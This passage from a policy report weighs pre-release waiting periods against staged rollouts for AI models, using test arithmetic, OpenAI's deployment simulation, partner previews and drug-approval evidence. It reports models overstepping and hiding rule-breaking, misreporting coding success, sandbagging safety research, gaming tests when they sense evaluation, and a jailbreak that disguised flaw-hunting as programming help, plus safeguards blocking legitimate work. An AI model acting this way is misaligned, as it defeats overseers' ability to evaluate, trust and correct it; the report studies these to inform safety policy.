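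Some reports of abilities noticed after release are disputed. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and a reader replied with a link to a purported refutation.

Researchers had been studying AI codebreaking on easier material. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted postcards, most of which used simple ciphers that replace each letter with another symbol. Their study appeared in June, three months before people began working through Tomokiyo's list with newer models.

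GPT-6 Astra could presumably already break harder ciphers when OpenAI finished it, because it could write the tools it needed. One tester with Tomokiyo's list could have discovered this in a day, so a 14-day wait was long enough, but nobody testing a model for safety had much reason to try.

One argument for early release is that people outside AI companies know which problems are worth trying. The historian Benjamin Breen thinks current models do best where experts have already listed unsolved problems, the data is digitized and a solution can be clearly proved or disproved (*AI labs need to start funding historical research*, 2026). A developer cannot hire someone from every field that has such a list. A waiting period could bring in some of this expertise if the developer had to give outside specialists access, but the usual evaluators would mostly repeat their usual tests.

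The same reasoning is less reassuring when the ability is dangerous. GPT-6 Astra broke the Enigma message by treating it as a research problem and building its own tools, much as it did in Zero Energy, so an amateur had seen it work this way about ten weeks before AISI published its result. If the first outsider to discover a dangerous ability is a criminal, nobody else may hear of it. A wait is therefore more valuable for dangerous abilities than for useful ones, but a developer cannot know which kind the model has until someone has looked.

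### All the cases together

The table combines these cases with the jailbreaks. Days run from public release unless the entry gives another starting point, and "or fewer" means someone may have noticed the problem before it became public.

| Case | Days until it surfaced | Would a wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreaks** | | |
| Fable 5, Amazon's technique | 2 or fewer | Yes, 14 days to find it and 30 to repair it |
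| Fable 5, Pliny's claim | A few at most | Probably not |
| Constitutional Classifiers challenge | 7 or fewer, from the challenge's opening | Perhaps, with 90 days |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's jailbreak | Found in an evaluation | Yes, 14 days to check the repair |
| GPT-5.6, AISI's jailbreaks | Found before release | Only by allowing more rounds of repair |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5, vendor's claims | 1 or 2 | Yes, 14 days if the vendor had access |
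| **Misbehavior** | | |
| Bing, hostile replies | 9 or fewer, after a complaint 76 days before release | Only if Microsoft had acted on what testers found |
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | 3, from the update | Yes, 14 days if the rule covered updates |
| Grok, antisemitic posts | Less than 1, from the change of instructions | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated attacks | Public at launch | Perhaps, 30 days to finish investigating |
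| GPT-6 Astra, holding back | 63 or fewer | Perhaps, with 90 days and continued staff use |
| **Abilities** | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 89 or fewer | Only if the test was ready in time |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | Tested before release, public after 14 | Yes, 30 days to warn defenders |
| GPT-6 Astra, Enigma message | 19 or fewer | 14 days could have revealed it, but with no reason to delay |
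| GPT-6 Astra and others, historical ciphers | From about 12, counting from GPT-6 Astra's launch | 14 days could have revealed it, but with no reason to delay |

The table probably makes faults seem to surface faster than they do, because most of its cases are famous, and faults become famous partly because they are easy to see. A chatbot that praises Hitler makes the news the same day, while one that gives slightly worse medical advice to some patients might do so for a year before anyone notices. Including recent models adds to this bias. GPT-6 Astra had been out for only about three months by early December 2026, so any of its faults that take six months to appear could not be in the table yet.

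There is also no count of releases in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in its first year, but the table includes only the update that OpenAI withdrew. Without such a count, nobody can calculate how many days of delay each discovery would require. Suppose that a 30-day wait would have caught five of these faults. If developers had made 20 releases over the same period, the total delay would be 120 days for each fault caught, but if they had made 500, counting updates, it would be 3,000 days.

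## What more testing time can find: arithmetic and simulated use

Extra days before release help only if someone uses them to test the model. For faults that turn up at random in ordinary use, the number of test conversations matters more than the number of days, and simple probability shows how many it takes to find one. OpenAI has compared forecasts from simulated use with what its models did after release.

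### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a fault appears in a share p of a model's conversations. One test conversation misses it with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault appears on average once in 100,000 conversations, a team that runs 20,000 has about an 18% chance of seeing it. Even 100,000 conversations give only a 63% chance, because the fault may turn up twice in one batch and not at all in the next. With a million, the team is almost certain to see it.

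The public can have a million conversations with a model very quickly. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had held one conversation a week, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have appeared about 5,000 times in the first week.

The table gives the chance of seeing this fault during a wait, depending on how many conversations testers run each day.

| Test conversations a day | 14-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
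|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 26% | 59% |
| 20,000 | 94% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Testers learn more from two weeks at 20,000 conversations a day than from three months at 1,000 a day. A developer that can run a million conversations in a day does not need a waiting period to find this kind of fault.

Frequent faults take even less testing to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that AI agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, 150 sessions give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

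The same formula shows how high the failure rate could be when testers see no failures. If n trials produce none, testers can solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the highest failure rate that would still give that result 5% of the time. The answer is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs once the prompt explained the harm. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700, which would mean 150 falsifications a day if customers gave the model a million such tasks daily.

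These figures hold only if somebody notices the fault when it appears. If a grader recognizes only half the cases, testers need twice as many conversations. OpenAI counted user approval as success in its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so no number of extra users would have exposed the flattery. The test conversations must also resemble real ones, because a million coding tasks will not reveal a fault that appears only when people discuss their medication.

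### Attackers and slow faults

A jailbreak almost never turns up in a random sample of ordinary conversations. An attacker searches for it, changing approach after each refusal and building on whatever partly worked. Finding one therefore depends more on hours of skilled work than on the number of conversations tested, as AISI's quick jailbreaks suggest. Two experts can do in one week roughly what one does in two, so a developer can get more of this testing by hiring people instead of waiting, as long as there are more experts to hire.

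Some faults take weeks or months to develop, so a one-day test would miss them even with ten thousand testers. A lonely user might come to depend on a chatbot over two months. An agent that keeps notes for weeks might come to treat an early mistake as an instruction.

If a fault takes 21 days of continuous use to develop, a 14-day wait cannot reveal it. A 30-day wait leaves nine days after the first test, too few to repair the model and repeat the test. A 90-day wait allows a first test, a month of repairs and a second test. Testers could shorten the process by giving the model a long artificial history, though they would have to guess which history causes the fault. Faults that develop slowly are probably the best technical argument for a long fixed wait, because more staff and computing power cannot fully replace weeks of use.

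### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried to get the benefit of mass use without releasing the model. It described its method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and other models count instances of known kinds. The researchers use these counts to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. Once the model is out, they repeat the counts on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

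The study used about 1.3 million real conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content and lying about using tools.

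The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes (92%) in which some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. OpenAI's older method, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got seven of the 13 right. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

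There were so few cases that a second miss would have cut the figure to 85%. Accuracy on large changes was 84% when Williams and colleagues included forms of dishonesty and other misalignment, for which the older method had no equivalent. Across both large and small changes in forbidden content, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the older method got 16. The simulation therefore seems better than the older tests, but by less than in the headline result.

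The simulation was not clearly better than assuming, without a test, that each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did best where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about, and came closer in eight of those 11 categories. The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although they revised them after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

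### What the simulation missed

The median forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was off by a factor of 1.5.

Some forecasts were much worse. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2. The simulation also forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 of encouraging emotional reliance, and there were 32.1. A developer that relied on these forecasts would have thought the model considerably safer than it was.

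Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product. When they used the same setting throughout and changed only the source of the conversations, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for OpenAI because engineers can make a simulation more realistic. It also means a 90-day wait would not have corrected the calculator-hacking forecast unless somebody had used the time to improve the simulation.

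Calculator hacking is also the method's main success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterward that their audit would have revealed it before release. However, the fault was fairly common, and they found no other new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

Simulated use still cannot reliably find rarer faults. The researchers assumed that an audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 samples, they could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring a behavior at one in 200,000 messages. A million-run simulation has less than a 10% chance of producing even one example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

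New kinds of use are harder to simulate. Every user message in the simulation comes from somebody talking to an older model. If people believed that model could not break historical ciphers or run a business unattended, few of them would have asked it to, so the simulation would contain few such requests. The new model also writes only one reply, so nobody responds to it, grows attached to it or discovers that it can do more than expected. In early experiments, the researchers saw no meaningful gain from simulating more turns. But people's habits change after a launch, and a longer wait won't reveal those changes because people aren't using the model yet.

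Tool use is also difficult to test, because an agent may edit files or send requests to live systems, and an untested model could cause the harm that testers want to prevent. OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

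These simulations indicated that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI still released it.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. External evaluators would therefore get more from a review window if the developer ran the simulation on its private conversations for them, or gave them a protected way to do so.

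### Models that recognize tests

More trials reduce random error, but they do not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In that case, a longer wait gives testers a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, but not of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Current models are good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, these scores are closer to an upper limit than to what models notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language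 Models* (2026) examined six models' internal activity instead of asking them, and found a distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six.

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

There are clear exceptions, though. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Two days after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026) reported an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task belonged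 to a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

OpenAI found an error in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in safety tests with their decisions in similar real situations, and all six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Naming the wrong purpose moved its results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. This may help explain the Fable 5.2 result, since the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behavior.

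Testers therefore cannot simply lower every score on the assumption that models behave better when watched. A test could pass a model that is hiding its faults or fail one that has misread the exercise, and supporters of a release standard have to account for both errors.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same weights as Fable 5.2. In 43% of automated audits, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about that or about the size of the change, which readers need to know to interpret the safety results.

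Simulated use seems to reduce the problem. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. It also reasoned, unprompted, about how its work was being overseen in 62% to 76% of alignment tests but only 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

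That comparison was favorable because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun. Before a launch, the new model has to continue conversations begun by an older one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style affected the judgments even after they regenerated up to nine messages. The effect may be small between successive OpenAI models, which write alike, but could be larger for an outside evaluator who tests one company's model on another's conversations.

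Other developers have begun to make similar checks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by how often the model mentioned being tested. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak test. The report cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is only weak reassurance.

### When a wait is worth its cost

A wait is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the delay plus the risk of holding the model. For one possible fault, the condition is

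q × D × f × H > C + R.

Here q is the chance that the finished model has the fault and earlier tests missed it. D is the chance that testers find it during the wait, and f is the chance that the developer then fixes it before release. H is the harm the fault would otherwise do between release and repair. On the right side, C is the loss from the delay, and R is the expected harm from theft, leaks or internal misuse while the developer holds the model. With several possible faults, the left side is the sum over all of them.

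Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, has an undetected fault that appears in one of every 100,000 conversations. During a 14-day wait, testers run 20,000 conversations a day, which gives them a 94% chance of finding the fault if it exists. The developer then has a 90% chance of fixing it in time. Without the wait, Heron would hold 50 million conversations a day and the fault would last five days, appearing 2,500 times. On average, the wait therefore prevents about 423 occurrences (0.2 × 0.94 × 0.9 × 2,500). Preventing that many rude replies hardly justifies keeping a useful product from the public for two weeks, but preventing even one instance of working help with a pathogen could. The fault would do much more harm if Heron were an open-weight model.

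Researchers have measured only parts of this condition. D is the best understood, at least for common faults in ordinary chat, because testers can count their trials and OpenAI has checked its forecasts against real use. For attacks, the only data are scattered times from expert testers, and there is almost no data on slow faults. Nobody has a good estimate of q, because private repairs and uneventful releases aren't counted. Individual repairs show that f is sometimes high. OpenAI's study counts bad replies, which helps in estimating H, but it does not measure what happened to the people who received them. Past delays give some evidence about C, and known security incidents show that R is above zero but don't give a rate.

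Even with these gaps, the condition can help in deciding how long a wait should be. At 20,000 test conversations a day, extending Heron's wait from 14 to 30 days raises D from 94% to 99.8% but more than doubles the delay. For a one-in-ten-million fault, the same extension raises D only from about 3% to 6%. The extra 16 days help much more with a fault that takes three weeks of use to develop, since D is zero on day 14 and may be high by day 30.

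## Releasing in stages instead of waiting

A developer can release a model to a few users first and the rest later, instead of making everyone wait. In a staged rollout, the early users do real work with the model, which testers can only imitate during a waiting period. The releases of 2026 suggest that staged rollouts work well for learning what a model can do and how it fails on long tasks. They are a poor test of whether safeguards will hold, because early users have little reason to attack them.

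### How a staged rollout works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found seven developers that disclose their release stages. Google's sequence is fairly typical. According to the index, the company may start with internal tests, then give the model to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of its users. Google may also add countries and languages gradually, and it requires extra testing before people under 18 get a product.

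Software engineers use the term "canary release" for a first release to a small share of users. The developer sends perhaps 1% of conversations to the new model, and software compares the results with limits set in advance. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests several triggers for an automatic return to the old version, including signs of leaked data and an unusual pattern of tool use. If none of these triggers occurs, the developer increases the share. This process requires detailed logs, which can leak private information unless the developer redacts them and restricts who can read them.

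OpenAI monitored GPT-5.6 at several levels during its limited preview. Classifiers checked answers as the model wrote them. In higher-risk cases, the system could pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. Flagged activity could also lead to a review of the whole account. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), looking across conversations helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional who asks similar questions.

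A developer can withdraw a hosted model by sending conversations back to its predecessor. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this with the GPT-4o update that flattered users. A developer can also cut off particular users, but only if it knows who they are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) therefore calls for identity checks, logging and revocable access for the most capable systems. Anthropic lacked such checks, so it had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June. Withdrawing a model does not take back the code or advice it has already produced.

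A small first stage can greatly reduce the number of people a fault reaches. Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, holds 50 million conversations a day and has a fault in one of every 100,000, so a full release produces 500 cases a day. A 1% stage produces five. If the developer needs five days to notice and repair the fault either way, the stage cuts the total from 2,500 cases to 25. But if the developer notices the fault only after 2,500 cases, the 1% stage would have to run for 500 days to reveal it. Because a small stage also produces fewer complaints, it helps most when somebody is reading the logs closely.

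Developers can't stage the release of an open-weight model this way once people have downloaded it, because they can't see how those people use their copies or switch those copies off. They can release a hosted version first, as Stability AI did with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but its weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

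### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI dealt with this problem in 2019 by releasing a model in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it published the second version. The third followed in August and the largest in November.

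Four research institutions studied the models in the meantime. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The second-largest version scored 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the difference was small, OpenAI became more willing to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the largest model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

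OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse of GPT-2 and found some discussion of it but no strong evidence that anyone was doing it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that they could easily have missed governments and skilled criminals. They also concluded that withholding the model no longer offered much protection, because motivated groups could build their own. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

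The nine months produced useful research, but it is hard to say that they prevented any harm. They did show that a limited stage protects people only until other developers catch up. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up with Mythos Preview in six to 12 months.

### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic and with partners

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it on April 7, 2026. The 24-hour review before that internal release missed problems in Anthropic's safety processes, which the company later said it had found only after using the model internally.

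Early versions sometimes took reckless steps to complete a task. When a researcher asked one to stop a single evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's. Another posted internal technical material publicly, which the user had not wanted. In a few cases, an early version broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Such concealment occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so a test of 20,000 interactions would probably have missed it. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version, which had received further training.

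Anthropic then gave the model to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing, whose terms limited them to cybersecurity work. By May 22, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

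The program also showed that finding flaws had become much easier than repairing them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched only 75 by May 22. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and someone first had to confirm that it was real.

A silent wait could have revealed the model's hacking ability, since Anthropic's own tests had already found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. But it would not have fixed anyone else's software. When a model is dangerous mainly because it can break into computer systems, giving defenders a head start may be worth more than anything the developer learns from the stage.

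This also justifies the 90-day figure better than bargaining does. By convention, software companies get 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it publishes it. If partners report flaws on the first day of a 90-day stage, the deadline for fixing them arrives just as the public gets the model. A 14-day stage would barely cover the average time to write one patch, let alone the time people need to install it.

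On June 2 Anthropic announced that about 150 more organizations from more than 15 countries would join Project Glasswing after meeting the company's security requirements. Many were in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. It launched Fable 5 seven days later. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards when it wrote that, but partners had no time to help test them that week.

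### One model for partners and another for the public

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted Glasswing partners and, at the same time, the more restricted Fable 5 to everyone else. Both were configurations of a new model, so Fable 5 itself never went through the long partner stage that Mythos Preview had.

Amazon's technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards shows why that mattered. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, but its researchers reported the technique only after the public launch. The technique disguised a request to find software flaws as ordinary programming help. Partners had no reason to do this because they were allowed to look for flaws, so fifty of them could have used Mythos Preview for a year without learning whether Fable 5's classifier would recognize the disguise.

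The public release also showed how much the safeguards annoyed ordinary users. Anthropic says Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, allows people to search source code for vulnerabilities. A partner stage with Mythos could not have revealed this annoyance either, because its partners did not face the same restrictions.

The split still has an advantage over holding the whole model back, because defenders can use its full abilities while the public uses a restricted version. The developer can also loosen the restrictions as it learns more. However, the split is only possible with hosted models, and it depends on the classifiers continuing to work.

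### GPT-5.6's limited preview

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 about a month after the company began briefing the US government on the model. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, all approved by the government. They could use the model through OpenAI's developer interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had not expected the government to approve each customer.

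The restriction covered all three versions of the model, including Luna, the smallest. If it had exempted Luna, OpenAI could have released the weakest version first, as it did with GPT-2. But OpenAI rated all three as "High" in cyber and biological capability, so releasing even Luna carried risks that releasing GPT-2 did not.

The administration hoped American intelligence agencies would find threats before foreign governments and criminals got access, but how it chose eligible customers was unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). There were no published criteria for ending the stage. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the public launch late on July 7 and released the model on July 9, 13 days after the preview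 began.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. If the official was right, OpenAI could have ended the preview at any time, which is hard to reconcile with the government approving each customer.

OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work as well as misuse. At the public launch, the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users could retry a blocked request with a weaker model. OpenAI described the stricter safeguards as a cautious start that it would adjust after seeing how people used the model. Either the preview with 20 companies had not settled how strict the safeguards should be, or OpenAI did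 not trust so small a sample.

AISI's experts found the documented jailbreaks, and OpenAI has said much less about what the partners found. The partners may have reported a lot in private, but the public evidence does not show that their 13 days of use exposed a serious fault.

There is also little sign of a major fault that only the public could have found. The Hugging Face break-in that July happened during OpenAI's safety testing. On August 3, OpenAI added results from an automated attacker to GPT-5.6's system card, so some of the new evidence after launch also came from testing.

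### Real users are not real attackers

Supporters of early staged release argue that if a model is simply held back, only the same few evaluators test it, on artificial tasks, whereas a limited release lets people use it on problems that matter to them. Glasswing's results support this argument. Mozilla, Cloudflare and dozens of other organizations searched their own code, checked the results and started fixing what they found, which no evaluator could have arranged. Anthropic's staff similarly uncovered rare misconduct by the model by giving it a great deal of real work.

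Critics can reply that partners are few, cooperative and unlike the people a developer most needs to worry about. Partners have signed agreements and may lose access if they misbehave. They also differ from ordinary customers, so a bank's security team, for example, is unlikely to discover how a model treats a lonely teenager. Because Mythos Preview was going only to a small group, Anthropic moved its tests of user wellbeing and political bias to an appendix of the system card.

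The reply is convincing about partners but less so about canary releases, which can include all kinds of people. A random 1% stage cuts accidental faults by about 99%, but an attacker can open many accounts to try to get in. Someone with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of having at least one in the first 1%, and one may be enough to build a weapon or steal a password database. For dangerous abilities, the developer should choose early users by identity instead of at random.

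Testing with real users also doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing or ignores the users. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update with real users, as Microsoft did with its hostile Bing chatbot, and both companies went ahead with the release.

Stages can also be too short to reveal much. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers on September 3 (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It began adding Business and Pro customers a day later (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A day is long enough to notice server failures, but hardly long enough to finish one of AISI's 43-hour network attacks, let alone to discover that the model holds back on safety research.

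### Putting stages inside a mandatory wait

A legislature could combine a waiting period with staged release by setting a minimum time before full public release and requiring the developer to widen access during that time. Suppose a 30-day wait for Heron starts on April 12, when both the weights and the classifier are final.

| Dates | Who has access | What they are likely to find | Response to a serious fault |
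|---|---|---|---|
| April 12 to 21 | Expert testers | Jailbreaks and dangerous abilities | Repair and test again |
| April 22 to May 1 | About 50 vetted organizations | Failures in long tasks, harmless work blocked | Suspend access and repair |
| May 2 to 11 | 1% of users | Rare faults in ordinary conversations | Return users to the old model |
| From May 12 | Everyone | Whatever the others missed | Return users to the old model |

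The last ten days before full release would provide five million real conversations, enough for a 39% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in ten million conversations. Testers running 20,000 conversations a day for all 30 days would have about a 6% chance. Experts would still use the model before people who have less reason to be careful.

Under this design, a repair also doesn't have to restart the whole wait. If the developer corrects a fault on May 6, it could repeat only the ten-day stage with 1% of users and release Heron on May 16, four days late. Restarting the whole wait would delay the release until June 5. A repair that changes the model's dangerous abilities should still go back to the experts, and someone other than the developer should decide which repairs qualify.

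The vetted organizations need to use the model with the same safeguards as the public for at least part of their stage. Otherwise the law would repeat the gap between Mythos and Fable. Some of these organizations should also be allowed, and preferably paid, to attack the safeguards, because cooperative customers will not do it for free.

Somebody has to choose these organizations, and early access is valuable. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose them, partly so that testers would not fear losing access after publishing an unflattering result. A board could also prevent the favoritism that Conner fears from the administration. It would need to work quickly, since taking a month to choose them would use up the whole waiting period.

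### Whether a limited release counts

A waiting-period rule must also specify whether giving a model to partners counts as releasing it. If it does, the wait delays defenders along with everyone else. A 30-day wait from Mythos Preview's announcement would have postponed Glasswing until May 7, and partners would have gone that month without a tool that found thousands of flaws in their software.

If a limited release doesn't count as a release, a developer could start selling on the first day and call its customers partners. Glasswing shows how hard it could be to tell a limited release from a general one. Anthropic says it set prices for participants, although it also committed $100 million in usage credits. The program grew from about 50 organizations to about 200 within two months. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need such tools,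 and a release to that many would no longer be limited in practice.

Another objection to letting a limited stage run indefinitely comes from *Beware delaying public deployment*, which suggests that such a stage probably misses most of the benefits of a public release, including a broad understanding of what current models can do, and so does little to narrow the gap between the company and the public.

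The better rule is probably to treat limited release as a separate category. A developer could begin a limited release during the wait, after expert testing, if it capped the number of organizations with access, checked their identities, logged their use and could cut them off. The cap might be 200, roughly Glasswing's size after its expansion. Giving more organizations access would count as public release, as would publishing the weights, even if only one partner had asked for them.

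## What drug approval shows about review time and later safety problems

Drug regulators have recorded safety problems with approved medicines for decades, so researchers can test whether longer reviews lead to fewer problems after a drug goes on sale. Nobody can test this yet for AI models, although proposals to license them, such as *Certified Safe* (2024), borrow from drug approval. The drug studies suggest that reviewers make worse decisions when they hurry to meet a deadline. They also suggest that many problems appear only after many patients have used a drug for years, so a few more weeks of review would not have revealed them.

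### Deadlines and the rush to meet them

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. It tests the drug in people, typically for five to ten years, and then sends the agency an application that can run to 100,000 pages. The FDA's reviewers had no time limit until 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more staff. In return, the agency promised to review 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or greatly improve on existing treatments. For standard drugs, it was 12 months at first and has been 10 since 1997.

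This kind of deadline is almost the reverse of a waiting period, because it sets the latest date a reviewer can finish rather than the earliest date a developer can release. The drug evidence therefore applies most directly to plans that give the evaluator a deadline, such as the one OpenAI proposed for CAISI.

The deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the new rules, a pending application's chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it.

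Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted withdrawals from the market for safety reasons and boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The rates they first reported were 14% for near-deadline drugs and 3% for the rest. The FDA then found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch". The corrected rates were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*.

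Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could change the result considerably. The 2012 study used 337 drugs and found that approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a later boxed warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. The second figure is very uncertain, because its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32.

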